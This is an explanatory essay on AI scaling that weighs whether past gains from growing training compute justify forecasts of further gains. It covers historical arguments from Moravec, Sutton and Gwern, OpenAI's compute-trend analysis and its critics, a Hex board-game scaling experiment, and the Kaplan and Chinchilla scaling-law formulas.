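# Recent machine-learning advances as evidence of what further orders of magnitude of computing power can do

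## The argument from past gains to further computing power

In machine learning, programs acquire abilities from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Most such systems today are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a computer tunes gradually until the network's outputs fit its training examples. This tuning takes computing power, or "compute", and developers have used far more of it over time. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, reported a 300,000-fold rise in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. Since 2012, neural networks have gone from labelling photographs to beating the best Go players, holding conversations and writing software.

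Many forecasters infer that further large increases in compute will bring further large gains in ability, and much of the case for expecting very powerful AI soon rests on this. People made the same inference long before modern neural networks existed, based on quite different kinds of evidence.

### Units and terms

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so three are a factor of 1,000 and half of one is a factor of about 3.2. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), by the AI-safety researcher Daniel Dewey, uses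 3.14 × 10²³. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need ten years to train GPT-3.

Developers use compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data; the GPT-3 figure is pretraining compute. In RL, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters uses two operations per parameter for each token it writes, and makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of a million problems. Writing those attempts takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about two-thirds of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Inference is the use of the finished model. The same model uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁶ for one of 100,000 tokens, so a long chain of reasoning can make one reply take a hundred times as much compute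 as another. "Training compute" covers pretraining and RL, while inference compute is counted separately and recurs with every answer.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually followed. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits (using base-two logarithms), or 2.08 in natural-logarithm units. If the probability is always 1/4, the loss is 2 bits. Some writers call loss log-perplexity.

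Effective compute measures gains from better methods and from more hardware on the same scale. If a laboratory uses ten times as much compute and also adopts a method that needs only a quarter of the operations to reach the same result, its effective compute grows 40-fold, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. The extra hardware accounts for 1.0 of these and the better method for 0.6.

### Four steps

The strongest version of the argument starts with fields that have little in common (board games, speech, images, text), in which systems that used a great deal of compute overtook systems built around expert knowledge. In language models, loss fell along a smooth curve over many orders of magnitude, and researchers used the curve to predict the loss of larger models correctly before training them. Observers have expected the curve to flatten before and were wrong. The methods are also simple enough to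 run at a larger scale without a new idea. Anyone who expects little from the next few factors of ten therefore needs to explain why the trend should break now.

The conclusion needs four separate claims:

1. Correlation: gains in ability accompanied increases in compute.
2. Causation: the compute produced the gains, rather than better methods or better data.
3. Extrapolation: the relation continues beyond the range that anyone has measured.
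4. Relevance: what the measurements track is what matters in the world.

Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of the four claims, given the ones before it, should be about 41 per cent sure that all four are true.

Correlation is the easiest to check, but a list of famous successes can't establish it. The evidence must also cover cases where compute stayed the same, or where it rose and ability did not. Causation is harder to check because the same budget tends to pay for compute and other improvements. A laboratory that spends a hundred times more on a training run usually also has more researchers, cleaner data and a few more years of other people's published techniques. If those caused most of the past gains, buying more compute alone would improve ability less than the past gains suggest.

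A trend that has held for six orders of magnitude is decent evidence about the seventh and much weaker evidence about the twelfth. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but also lists prominent dissenters, such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who denies that scaled-up language models will reach human-level AI. Part of the sceptics' case is that machines need far more experience than people do. The article's author qualified for a driving licence after 50 supervised hours, while the driving system of the robotaxi company Waymo has covered more than 200 million miles. This objection is strongest for skills for which nobody can supply that many examples. It gives less reason to expect gains to slow for text, as long as enough new text is available.

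It is harder to notice when the measured gains are not relevant to useful work. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts, 2025) points out that language models had passed human scores on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. Better benchmarks have narrowed this gap without closing it. The research group METR rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take a human programmer. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. METR's uncertainty range for the latter figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, and its tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much paid work. Loss is even less closely related to work an employer would pay for. *Extrapolating GPT-N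 performance*, a post that projects GPT-3's benchmark results to larger models, has to fit separate trends for those results because the scaling laws describe only the prediction of the next token.

One can therefore accept the loss curves and still reject the conclusion. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptic's post from the years after GPT-3, lays out "the enthusiast's argument", which starts from the premise that loss will keep scaling. The sceptic predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. Lee's 12-hour figure makes that prediction look wrong. But the models of 2026 had also had heavy reinforcement learning, so the prediction's failure doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from larger pretraining runs.

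### Where the argument came from

The early version of the argument was about hardware. Moravec (1976), a roboticist, estimated in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operators, such as edge detectors, to a million-pixel image every second. A PDP-10, then the standard machine in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds to apply one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match the visual system. Moravec put the general gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of about a million. He compared AI to aviation before good engines. An underpowered aircraft has to be nearly perfect to leave the ground, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can then improve a bad aeroplane by flying it.

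In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, saw no guarantee that existing ideas would suffice even with a billion times the processing power, though he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. He also proposed a test. By Moravec's own numbers, a newer machine could fully process one image in 32,000 seconds, so if brute force solved vision, someone willing to wait about nine hours could show it. This is a good objection to the causal step, because a slow computer can do the same computation as a fast one if given enough time. The objection has less force for systems that learn, because they must process millions of images before they can interpret one, which would have taken too long for any laboratory in 1976.

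Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes something closer to a natural experiment. He argues that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990, because falling prices went into more machines instead of faster ones, and that progress was poor. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that read text and recognised speech began to work. Chess serves as a comparison group, because manufacturers lent chess programmers their best machines throughout. Chess programs kept improving, up to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. This match between the timing of progress and the growth of computing power is better evidence than a run of successes. However, it does not isolate the effect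 of computing power, since Moravec also notes that the newer programs learned from examples where the older ones relied on hand-crafting, and that a speech recogniser of 1992 drew on hundreds of hours of recorded speech.

Moravec's forecast of when machines would match people is shakier. He estimated that the retina's edge and motion detection would take about 1,000 MIPS. Since the brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, he concluded that matching it would take about 100 million MIPS, and he expected home computers to reach that level before 2030. He checked this estimate against Deep Blue, which played chess at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that total. The check works only if Kasparov, its opponent, could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec calls plausible but does not measure.

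In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, moved the argument from hardware to methods. He reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built human knowledge into their systems, which helped only for a while, and a general method that could use more computation overtook those systems. Deep Blue won at chess by massive search, and Go programs added learning from self-play some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on phonemes and the anatomy of the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

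*The Bitter Lesson* supports weaker conclusions than people often draw from it. It gives no rate of improvement, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. In each of its four fields, the breakthrough needed a suitable method as well as the compute to run it, which suggests the two are complements. A reader could finish the essay expecting great things of compute and still think the next advance depends on another idea.

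The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the quantitative case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He had expected the curves to bend at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and used much the same design, stayed on the forecast line. It had also learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, an ability no one had built in. Gwern used these results to argue for a strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have one architecture that scales, larger networks trained on more data will develop more sophisticated behaviour by themselves. The weak version, which he attributes to Google's DeepMind, holds that researchers still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, using compute to find them.

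Gwern argues that better prediction of text eventually requires intelligence because the easy gains run out. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each, and learning how common each letter is reduces that to about 5. Much later in training, learning to use "he" and "she" perfectly would lower the average by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader notices when a program confuses them. The last small reductions would require consistency, causal knowledge and reasoning. Gwern says he long found this argument unconvincing, because learning all this might have taken more text than exists, but the GPT-3 results changed his mind.

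Gwern says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he appears to have taken the first figure in bits and the second in natural-logarithm units. In natural-logarithm units, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the fall is about a quarter. If anything, the correction makes the argument more striking, because a smaller change in loss accompanied the same new abilities. It also shows how loosely loss and ability are connected. Gwern projected that another factor of 1,000 in compute would lower the loss to 1.24, but said he did not know what a model at that level would be able to do. Six years later, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects transformative new capabilities at losses the company has yet to reach, and also says he does not know which capabilities those will be.

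### What more compute would do, and whether anyone will build it

Dewey estimates the future supply of compute by multiplying training budgets by the amount of computation a dollar will buy. He assumes budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion per training run, the upper end being what a project on the scale of the Apollo programme might spend. He also assumes that a dollar will buy 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP after hardware has become cheaper for 20 to 50 years. The largest runs would then use 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP, between 4.5 and 10.5 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used.

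He estimates what such runs would produce, if they happened, by comparing models with the human brain. If one second of brain activity is equivalent to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a model performs about ten operations per parameter each time it runs, then a model with 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters would match the brain. He roughly doubles that, because a model trained to use computing power efficiently has to be larger than one trained until it stops improving. He concludes that there is a reasonable chance of matching human abilities on all but the most difficult-to-train tasks, even with no progress in algorithms. The argument is weak on data, because his formulas give anywhere from 10¹² to 10²⁶ training examples, a range of 14 orders of magnitude, compared with six for compute. In 2022 he warned that newer models got better results with more data and fewer parameters than his formulas assumed.

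A forecaster can misjudge who will pay for computing power and still be right about what it can do. Moravec thought in 1998 that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate a single human, and Gwern doubted in 2020 that GPT-3 would set off an arms race. Both were wrong about who would pay, but neither mistake counts against what they said computing power could do.

People also make the reverse mistake of reading a pause in building as a failure of scaling. Successive GPT models used to be about two orders of magnitude apart in computing power, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). To make a jump of that size every two years, a company would have to increase its computing capacity tenfold each year, which Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI calls unrealistic. A jump every three years would require a fivefold annual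 increase. If a company skips a larger run because its chips are busy serving customers, that is not evidence of what the run would have achieved. Building does still depend on what companies expect from scaling, since they will keep paying for larger runs only while they expect the gains to cover the cost.

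## AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, 2012–2018

*AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018) reported a 300,000-fold rise in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet, a neural network that sorted photographs into categories, won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in September 2012 and drew many researchers to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned Go by playing against itself and beat the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a top-ranked human player. Many readers took the rise in compute as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner than they had thought.

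### How OpenAI measured the rise

Few papers at the time reported the compute used, so OpenAI estimated it in two ways. One was to count operations, when a paper described its network in enough detail. AlexNet needs 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image, each counted as two FLOP. Learning from an image takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, because the computer also goes backwards through the network to adjust the parameters. Training took 90 passes through 1.2 million images, so the total is a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

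The other method uses the hardware's speed and the training time. AlexNet's developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second. OpenAI assumed that the chips ran at a third of their peak, which again gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. It claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for measuring a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. An increase of that size puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

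From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, training compute grew by 5.5 orders of magnitude in just over five years. That is about 18 doublings, one every 3.4 months, or roughly a factor of ten each year. OpenAI found in a 2019 addendum that compute had doubled only about every two years between 1959 and 2012. Faster chips explain part of the change, but it came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most of the large results of 2012–2014 used one to eight GPUs, and most of those of 2014–2016 used 10 to 100.

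OpenAI itself concluded, fairly cautiously, that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many existing fields, that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon, and that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains made safety work urgent. But its graph plots compute against date, not ability. OpenAI also listed important results that had needed little compute. One was the Transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, which took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train in 2017, some 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero.

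### Later estimates of the trend

OpenAI fitted its trend to 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used 123 and found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. For the years between AlexNet and AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, it found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. OpenAI had therefore measured its period correctly, but compute grew faster in those years than it did over 2010 to 2022 as a whole.

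Sevilla and colleagues suspect that two trends in training compute overlapped. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began to train models with 100 to 1,000 times more compute than the existing trend implied, and compute in this new group then doubled only about every ten months. On this account, the increase from AlexNet, in the old group, to AlphaGo Zero, in the new one, includes a one-time jump in budgets. They are not confident that the two trends are distinct, and a single trend that slowed after 2017 would also fit. In either case, AlphaGo Zero was an expensive demonstration. They cite a rough estimate of $35 million for its training, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years later.

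When Epoch AI updated these estimates in 2024, it excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master from its preferred trend for the largest models because those two alone change the whole trend. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data. Excluding them, growth at the frontier slowed to 4.2-fold a year after about 2018; including them lowers that rate to 3.3-fold because the starting point is so high. A 2021 post, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted about ten doublings in the compute of the largest training run between 2015 and 2018 and less than one in the following three years. By then, a model would have needed around 100 times GPT-3's compute to stay on OpenAI's trend.

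Growth then resumed at a lower rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing about 10,000-fold in total. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is that of xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 3,000 times AlphaGo Zero's total and a billion times AlexNet's.

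### Two readings of the same record

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2018, used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was plausible in the near term. He inferred future gains from past ones, with compute growing tenfold every year.

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that the same data can support the opposite conclusion. Observers already knew how much AI had improved, he argued, and OpenAI's analysis showed that the improvement had taken far more compute than they had assumed. Each unit of compute must therefore have achieved less, and the growth was harder to sustain than they had assumed. He considered this the default reading, because people in other fields worry when research spending rises sharply and results do not.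 In drug development, the best-known case, output has stayed roughly steady while spending has grown exponentially.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the growth rate. Suppose scores on a test rose by 55 points in five years, compute caused the whole gain, and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

| Growth of compute | Orders of magnitude in five years | Points per factor of ten | Gain from three more orders of magnitude | Years to get there at the same rate |
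|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 0.75 | 73 | 220 | 20 |
| 4.1-fold a year | 3.1 | 18 | 54 | 5 |
| 300,000-fold in five years | 5.5 | 10 | 30 | 2.7 |

Replacing the first row's estimate with the last row's cuts the expected return on a thousandfold increase in compute from 220 points to 30. The forecast for next year is still 11 points in every row, provided that compute keeps growing at that row's rate. The low return matters once growth slows. If compute in the last row grew fivefold a year instead of more than tenfold, the yearly gain would fall from 11 points to 7. If better methods had caused half of the original gain, each tenfold increase in compute would have added only 5 points.

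The pessimistic reading therefore depends heavily on its second claim, that spending could not keep up. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that experiments growing at OpenAI's rate would soon become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser (2022), in another paper titled *AI and Compute*, estimated that on the 3.4-month trend a single training run would cost more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026. Halving the price of an operation every two years would delay this only until May 2027. They noted that GPT-3 had already used less than a fifth of the computing power the trend line required.

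They were right about that trend. They also expected progress to depend less on scaling and more on better algorithms and specialised applications, which has not happened so far, since companies have kept increasing compute fivefold a year. Cost is still a concern. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year, which would mean about 500-fold in five years. It also attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach nine months, because longer ones would not make economic sense. Investors may also slow scaling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see the returns before deciding on the next one than commit to a 1,000-fold increase at once.

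*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum essay, disputes Garfinkel's first step. It treats capability as the product of compute and algorithm quality, so if compute turns out to be higher than anyone thought, either the algorithms are worse than they seemed or capability is greater than it seemed. Garfinkel's conclusion follows only if observers already know capability precisely, which the essay doubts. This objection is fair for 2018, when researchers had no common scale for a Go program and an image classifier. But it is a weak basis for optimism, and the essay partly concedes this by calling Garfinkel's adjustment probably the right default.

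The essay's other argument is that a training run might produce something like an 18-year-old's abilities once it uses as much computation as a brain does in 18 years. If the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, that threshold is roughly 10²⁵ operations. The gains from earlier tenfold increases in computing power would then matter little. The author expected a run of this size within five years, even if growth in computing slowed. That forecast held, since Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the essay's argument also assumed algorithms as good as the brain's, so reaching the threshold could not by itself show whether the argument was right. Garfinkel had anticipated the argument in a note. He wrote that it needs a good estimate of the brain's computation, enough growth to reach it, and a reason to think that reaching it is nearly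 sufficient, and he doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for all three at once.

### Why the two systems make a poor comparison

The record that both sides relied on doesn't show the return on compute. AlexNet learned to label images from 1.2 million examples that people had already labelled. AlphaGo Zero generated its own examples by playing, and searched through possible moves both to learn and to play. AlexNet's performance is measured by error rate and AlphaGo Zero's by playing strength, and no formula converts one into the other. Even expressing the Go gains in standard deviations of human skill doesn't give a common measure of what the 300,000-fold increase in compute achieved.

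The growth factor for training compute depends on which systems one compares. In OpenAI's figures, compute for image networks alone rose roughly 900-fold from AlexNet to Google's Xception. For games, the rise was about 65 million-fold from DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games with about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, to AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend among game-playing systems.

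Training GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as training AlphaGo Zero, yet GPT-3 can write essays and passable computer code, while AlphaGo Zero can only play Go. The difference in compute explains very little of this difference in ability, which comes from the data and the task. Measuring the effect of compute alone requires keeping the task and method fixed and changing only the scale.

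### A controlled experiment with Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones, an independent researcher in London, trained about 200 models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so an experimenter can make the game harder by enlarging the board without changing anything else. Jones used AlphaZero, the general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, in which a neural network proposes moves and evaluates positions, a tree search looks ahead to improve on the proposed moves, and the network learns from the resulting games. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and training them all took about 500 GPU-hours.

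Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and measured their strength by playing them against each other in about 700 million games. He scored them with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the odds of winning. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Elo ratings have no natural zero, so he set it at perfect play, using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, as the reference.

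For each board, Jones then took the best rating that any model had reached with a given amount of compute. Plotted against compute, these ratings follow a curve of the same shape on every board. At first, more compute makes no difference and the models play at random. Then the rating climbs steadily, by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, until it levels off at perfect play. Doubling the compute adds about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three, and a tenfold advantage wins about 95 per cent of games. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 multiplies it by about 120,000. That range is nearly as wide as the one between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, but it covers a single kind of task and a single method.

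This makes the Hex result much better evidence that compute causes gains. But the straight line joins the best models at each amount of compute, and any single network levels off if its training continues. The 500-point gain therefore requires dividing the extra compute suitably between larger networks and longer runs.

Jones also found that curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and that the error shrank quickly with each board he added to the fit. The same formula implies that perfect play on a 19×19 board would take about 280 million times as much compute as on a 9×9 board. Jones could not have checked this estimate, because MoHex plays perfectly only up to 9×9.

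Jones offers a simple picture of why doubling compute has the effect it does. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, as if training collected strategies and the best one decided the game. A player with twice the compute then wins exactly two-thirds of the time. This picture fits the results only approximately. Ten times the compute would give odds of ten to one, whereas a 500-point Elo advantage means odds of about 18 to one. Jones acknowledges that the fit might be a coincidence.

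Compute can also be used during play, to let the program search further before each move. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training compute allowed Jones to cut the search compute about 15-fold at the same strength, until the program hardly searched at all. He had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, since search has to find a good move in only one position while training has to improve play in all of them. The larger training run saves compute overall only if the original program would have used more than about ten times its training compute in play over its lifetime. The effect of search is also regular enough to forecast. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to Jones's data for one network and extrapolated it accurately to larger searches.

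Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago and again found that Elo rises with the logarithm of compute, at similar rates in the two games. Jones had wondered whether the absence of sudden jumps was specific to Hex and its simple rules. These results make that less likely, but they cover only board games.

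### From board games to open-ended work

The ceiling on ratings in Hex comes from the game. An experimenter who had only a 3×3 board would see ratings stop rising very early and might conclude that more compute no longer helps, even though the same method keeps improving with more compute on a 9×9 board. A flat score can mean that the test leaves no room for improvement. In Hex this can be checked, because MoHex provides the perfect score. There is no perfect scientist or manager to compare a model with, so in such work it is much harder to tell a ceiling in the task from a failure of the method.

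Games also allow unlimited practice, because the rules are exact, a computer can play thousands of games a second, and every game ends with a clear winner. *On AI and Compute* says board games are probably the ideal case for reinforcement learning and notes that a person would need about 300 years to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero did. One commenter on the essay compared AlphaZero with a blackbird, which has an enormous range of possible movements in the real world and may not survive its first serious mistake. The commenter doubted that trial and error on AlphaZero's scale could work where no realistic simulation exists. The objection is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers.

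Elo ratings are also hard to apply outside games. A gain of 500 points means that a program nearly always beats its predecessor, which is what matters in a contest. But Elo doesn't measure whether a program can design a drug or inspect a bridge at all, so the figure of 500 points per tenfold increase in computing power can't be used as a rate of progress in other fields. The design of the experiment can be reused where there is a score that responds to small improvements and a method that stays the same as its scale changes. Predicting text meets both requirements, which is why researchers could fit scaling laws to language models.

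## GPT-2 to GPT-4: how prediction error fell with compute

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) are all Transformers trained on the same task, so their results are much easier to compare than those of AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. In the same years researchers found formulas for how loss falls as compute grows, and OpenAI used one to forecast GPT-4's loss near the start of its training run.

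GPT-2's training compute has to be estimated. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues normally trained their networks on about 131 billion tokens. Training a network of GPT-2's size, 1.5 billion parameters, on that many tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is a reasonable stand-in for GPT-2 itself. GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and training compute for competitive and safety reasons, but Epoch AI estimates the compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On these figures, compute rose about 270-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and another 63-fold to GPT-4, or roughly 17,000-fold (4.2 orders of magnitude) in all.

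### Error and data in 2017

An early formula related error to data instead of compute. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took good existing designs for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained each on larger and larger slices of a dataset, roughly doubling the slice each time, and spent about 50 years of GPU time in total. For a network of fixed size, error followed

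error = a × m^b + c

where m is the number of training examples, a is a constant that depends on the problem, b is a negative exponent that sets how fast error falls, and c is the error left once the network has no capacity to learn more. A relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another is called a power law, and it makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes.

When the researchers increased the size of the translation network along with its data, the exponent was −0.128. At that rate, ten times the data cuts the error by about 25 per cent, and halving the error takes about 225 times the data. Existing theory predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1, and at −0.5 four times the data would halve the error. The exponents across the four fields ranged from −0.07 to −0.35, so halving the error takes from 7 to 20,000 times as much data, depending on the field.

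Hestness and colleagues also found that a better network design lowered the whole line without changing its slope. If so, a better design has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor at every scale, and researchers can separate the effects of method and scale. However, their slices covered only two or three orders of magnitude, and they expected every curve to flatten eventually as it approached an error that no model could remove.

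### Kaplan's straight lines

Kaplan and colleagues extended the range a great deal. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and fitted three formulas:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the loss per token in natural-logarithm units. N is the number of parameters, excluding the embeddings, which are the tables that turn tokens into numbers. D is the number of tokens in the dataset. C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each formula applies when the other two quantities are not limiting the model, and the compute formula also assumes that the developer divides the budget well between a larger network and more data. The exponents determine how fast the loss is predicted to fall as N, D or C grows, while the large constants depend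 on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning.

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 0.301 / 0.050 = 6.0 orders of magnitude more compute, a factor of a million. The 4.2 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4 would lower it by just under 40 per cent. The gain is slow but very regular, as the same relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

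The experiments also give evidence about what caused the error to fall, because most details of the design hardly mattered at a given size. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower ones. But the type of network did matter. LSTMs, an older kind that reads text one token at a time, matched Transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones. So more compute predictably reduces error within a family of methods, but the error also depends on which family is used.

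None of the three formulas includes a minimum loss. Nobody can know for certain which word comes next in most sentences, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their lines had to flatten eventually, but saw no sign of it in their data.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that its formulas eventually contradict each other. Its recipe puts most extra compute into larger networks, so the amount of text grows only as about C^0.26, where C is compute. At that rate, the formula for data implies that loss can fall no faster than C^−0.03, but the formula for compute predicts that it will fall as C^−0.05. The two lines cross at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (9 × 10²³ FLOP) and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten in compute. The laws must break down at or before that point, and the researchers conjectured that it might mark where a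 model has extracted all the reliable information in text.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) predicted that its trend of loss falling with compute would break down by roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, the loss predicted from compute would be lower than the training recipe's amount of text could allow. GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute a few months later. GPT-4 used about 23 times the predicted limit, well outside the stated margin, and its loss still followed the curve that OpenAI had fitted to smaller models. The predicted breakdown seems to reflect a limit of the recipe, which gave models too little text.

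### Chinchilla's formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked at DeepMind and trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted a single formula to the final losses:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is now the total number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model sees in training. E is the irreducible loss, what would remain for an ideal predictor of that body of text. The second term is the extra loss from having a network of finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. A and B set how large these shortfalls are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink. The fitted values are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. (The published paper rounds E and the exponents to 1.69, 0.34 and 0.28.)

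According to the formula, GPT-3's limited size added 0.06 to its prediction error, and its limited training text added 0.22. An infinitely large network trained on the same text would have removed only the 0.06.

The formula gives the best way to divide extra compute between N and D. Training takes about 6ND operations, so multiplying compute by k lets N grow by a factor of k^a and D by k^b, where a + b = 1. The best split shrinks both shortfalls at the same rate, so aα = bβ and a = β/(α+β). The reducible loss, which is the part above E, then falls with compute C as C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β), or 0.155 with these constants. A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 0.70.

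Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got different constants: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which makes γ 0.178. The table compares how much compute reduces prediction error under each fit.

| Fit | What falls | Exponent on compute | Cut from a tenfold increase | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
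| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | 0.050 | 11% | 1,000,000-fold |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss above 1.69 | 0.155 | 30% | 88-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss above 1.82 | 0.178 | 34% | 49-fold |

The larger percentages in the lower rows do not mean larger drops in total loss. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. For a run that divides that budget well between model size and training data, the original constants predict a reducible loss of 0.22. With ten times the compute, the predicted reducible loss falls to 0.16 and total loss falls from 1.92 to 1.85. Under the re-estimate, reducible loss falls by a larger percentage but starts lower, going from 0.16 to 0.10, so total loss falls only from 1.97 to 1.92.

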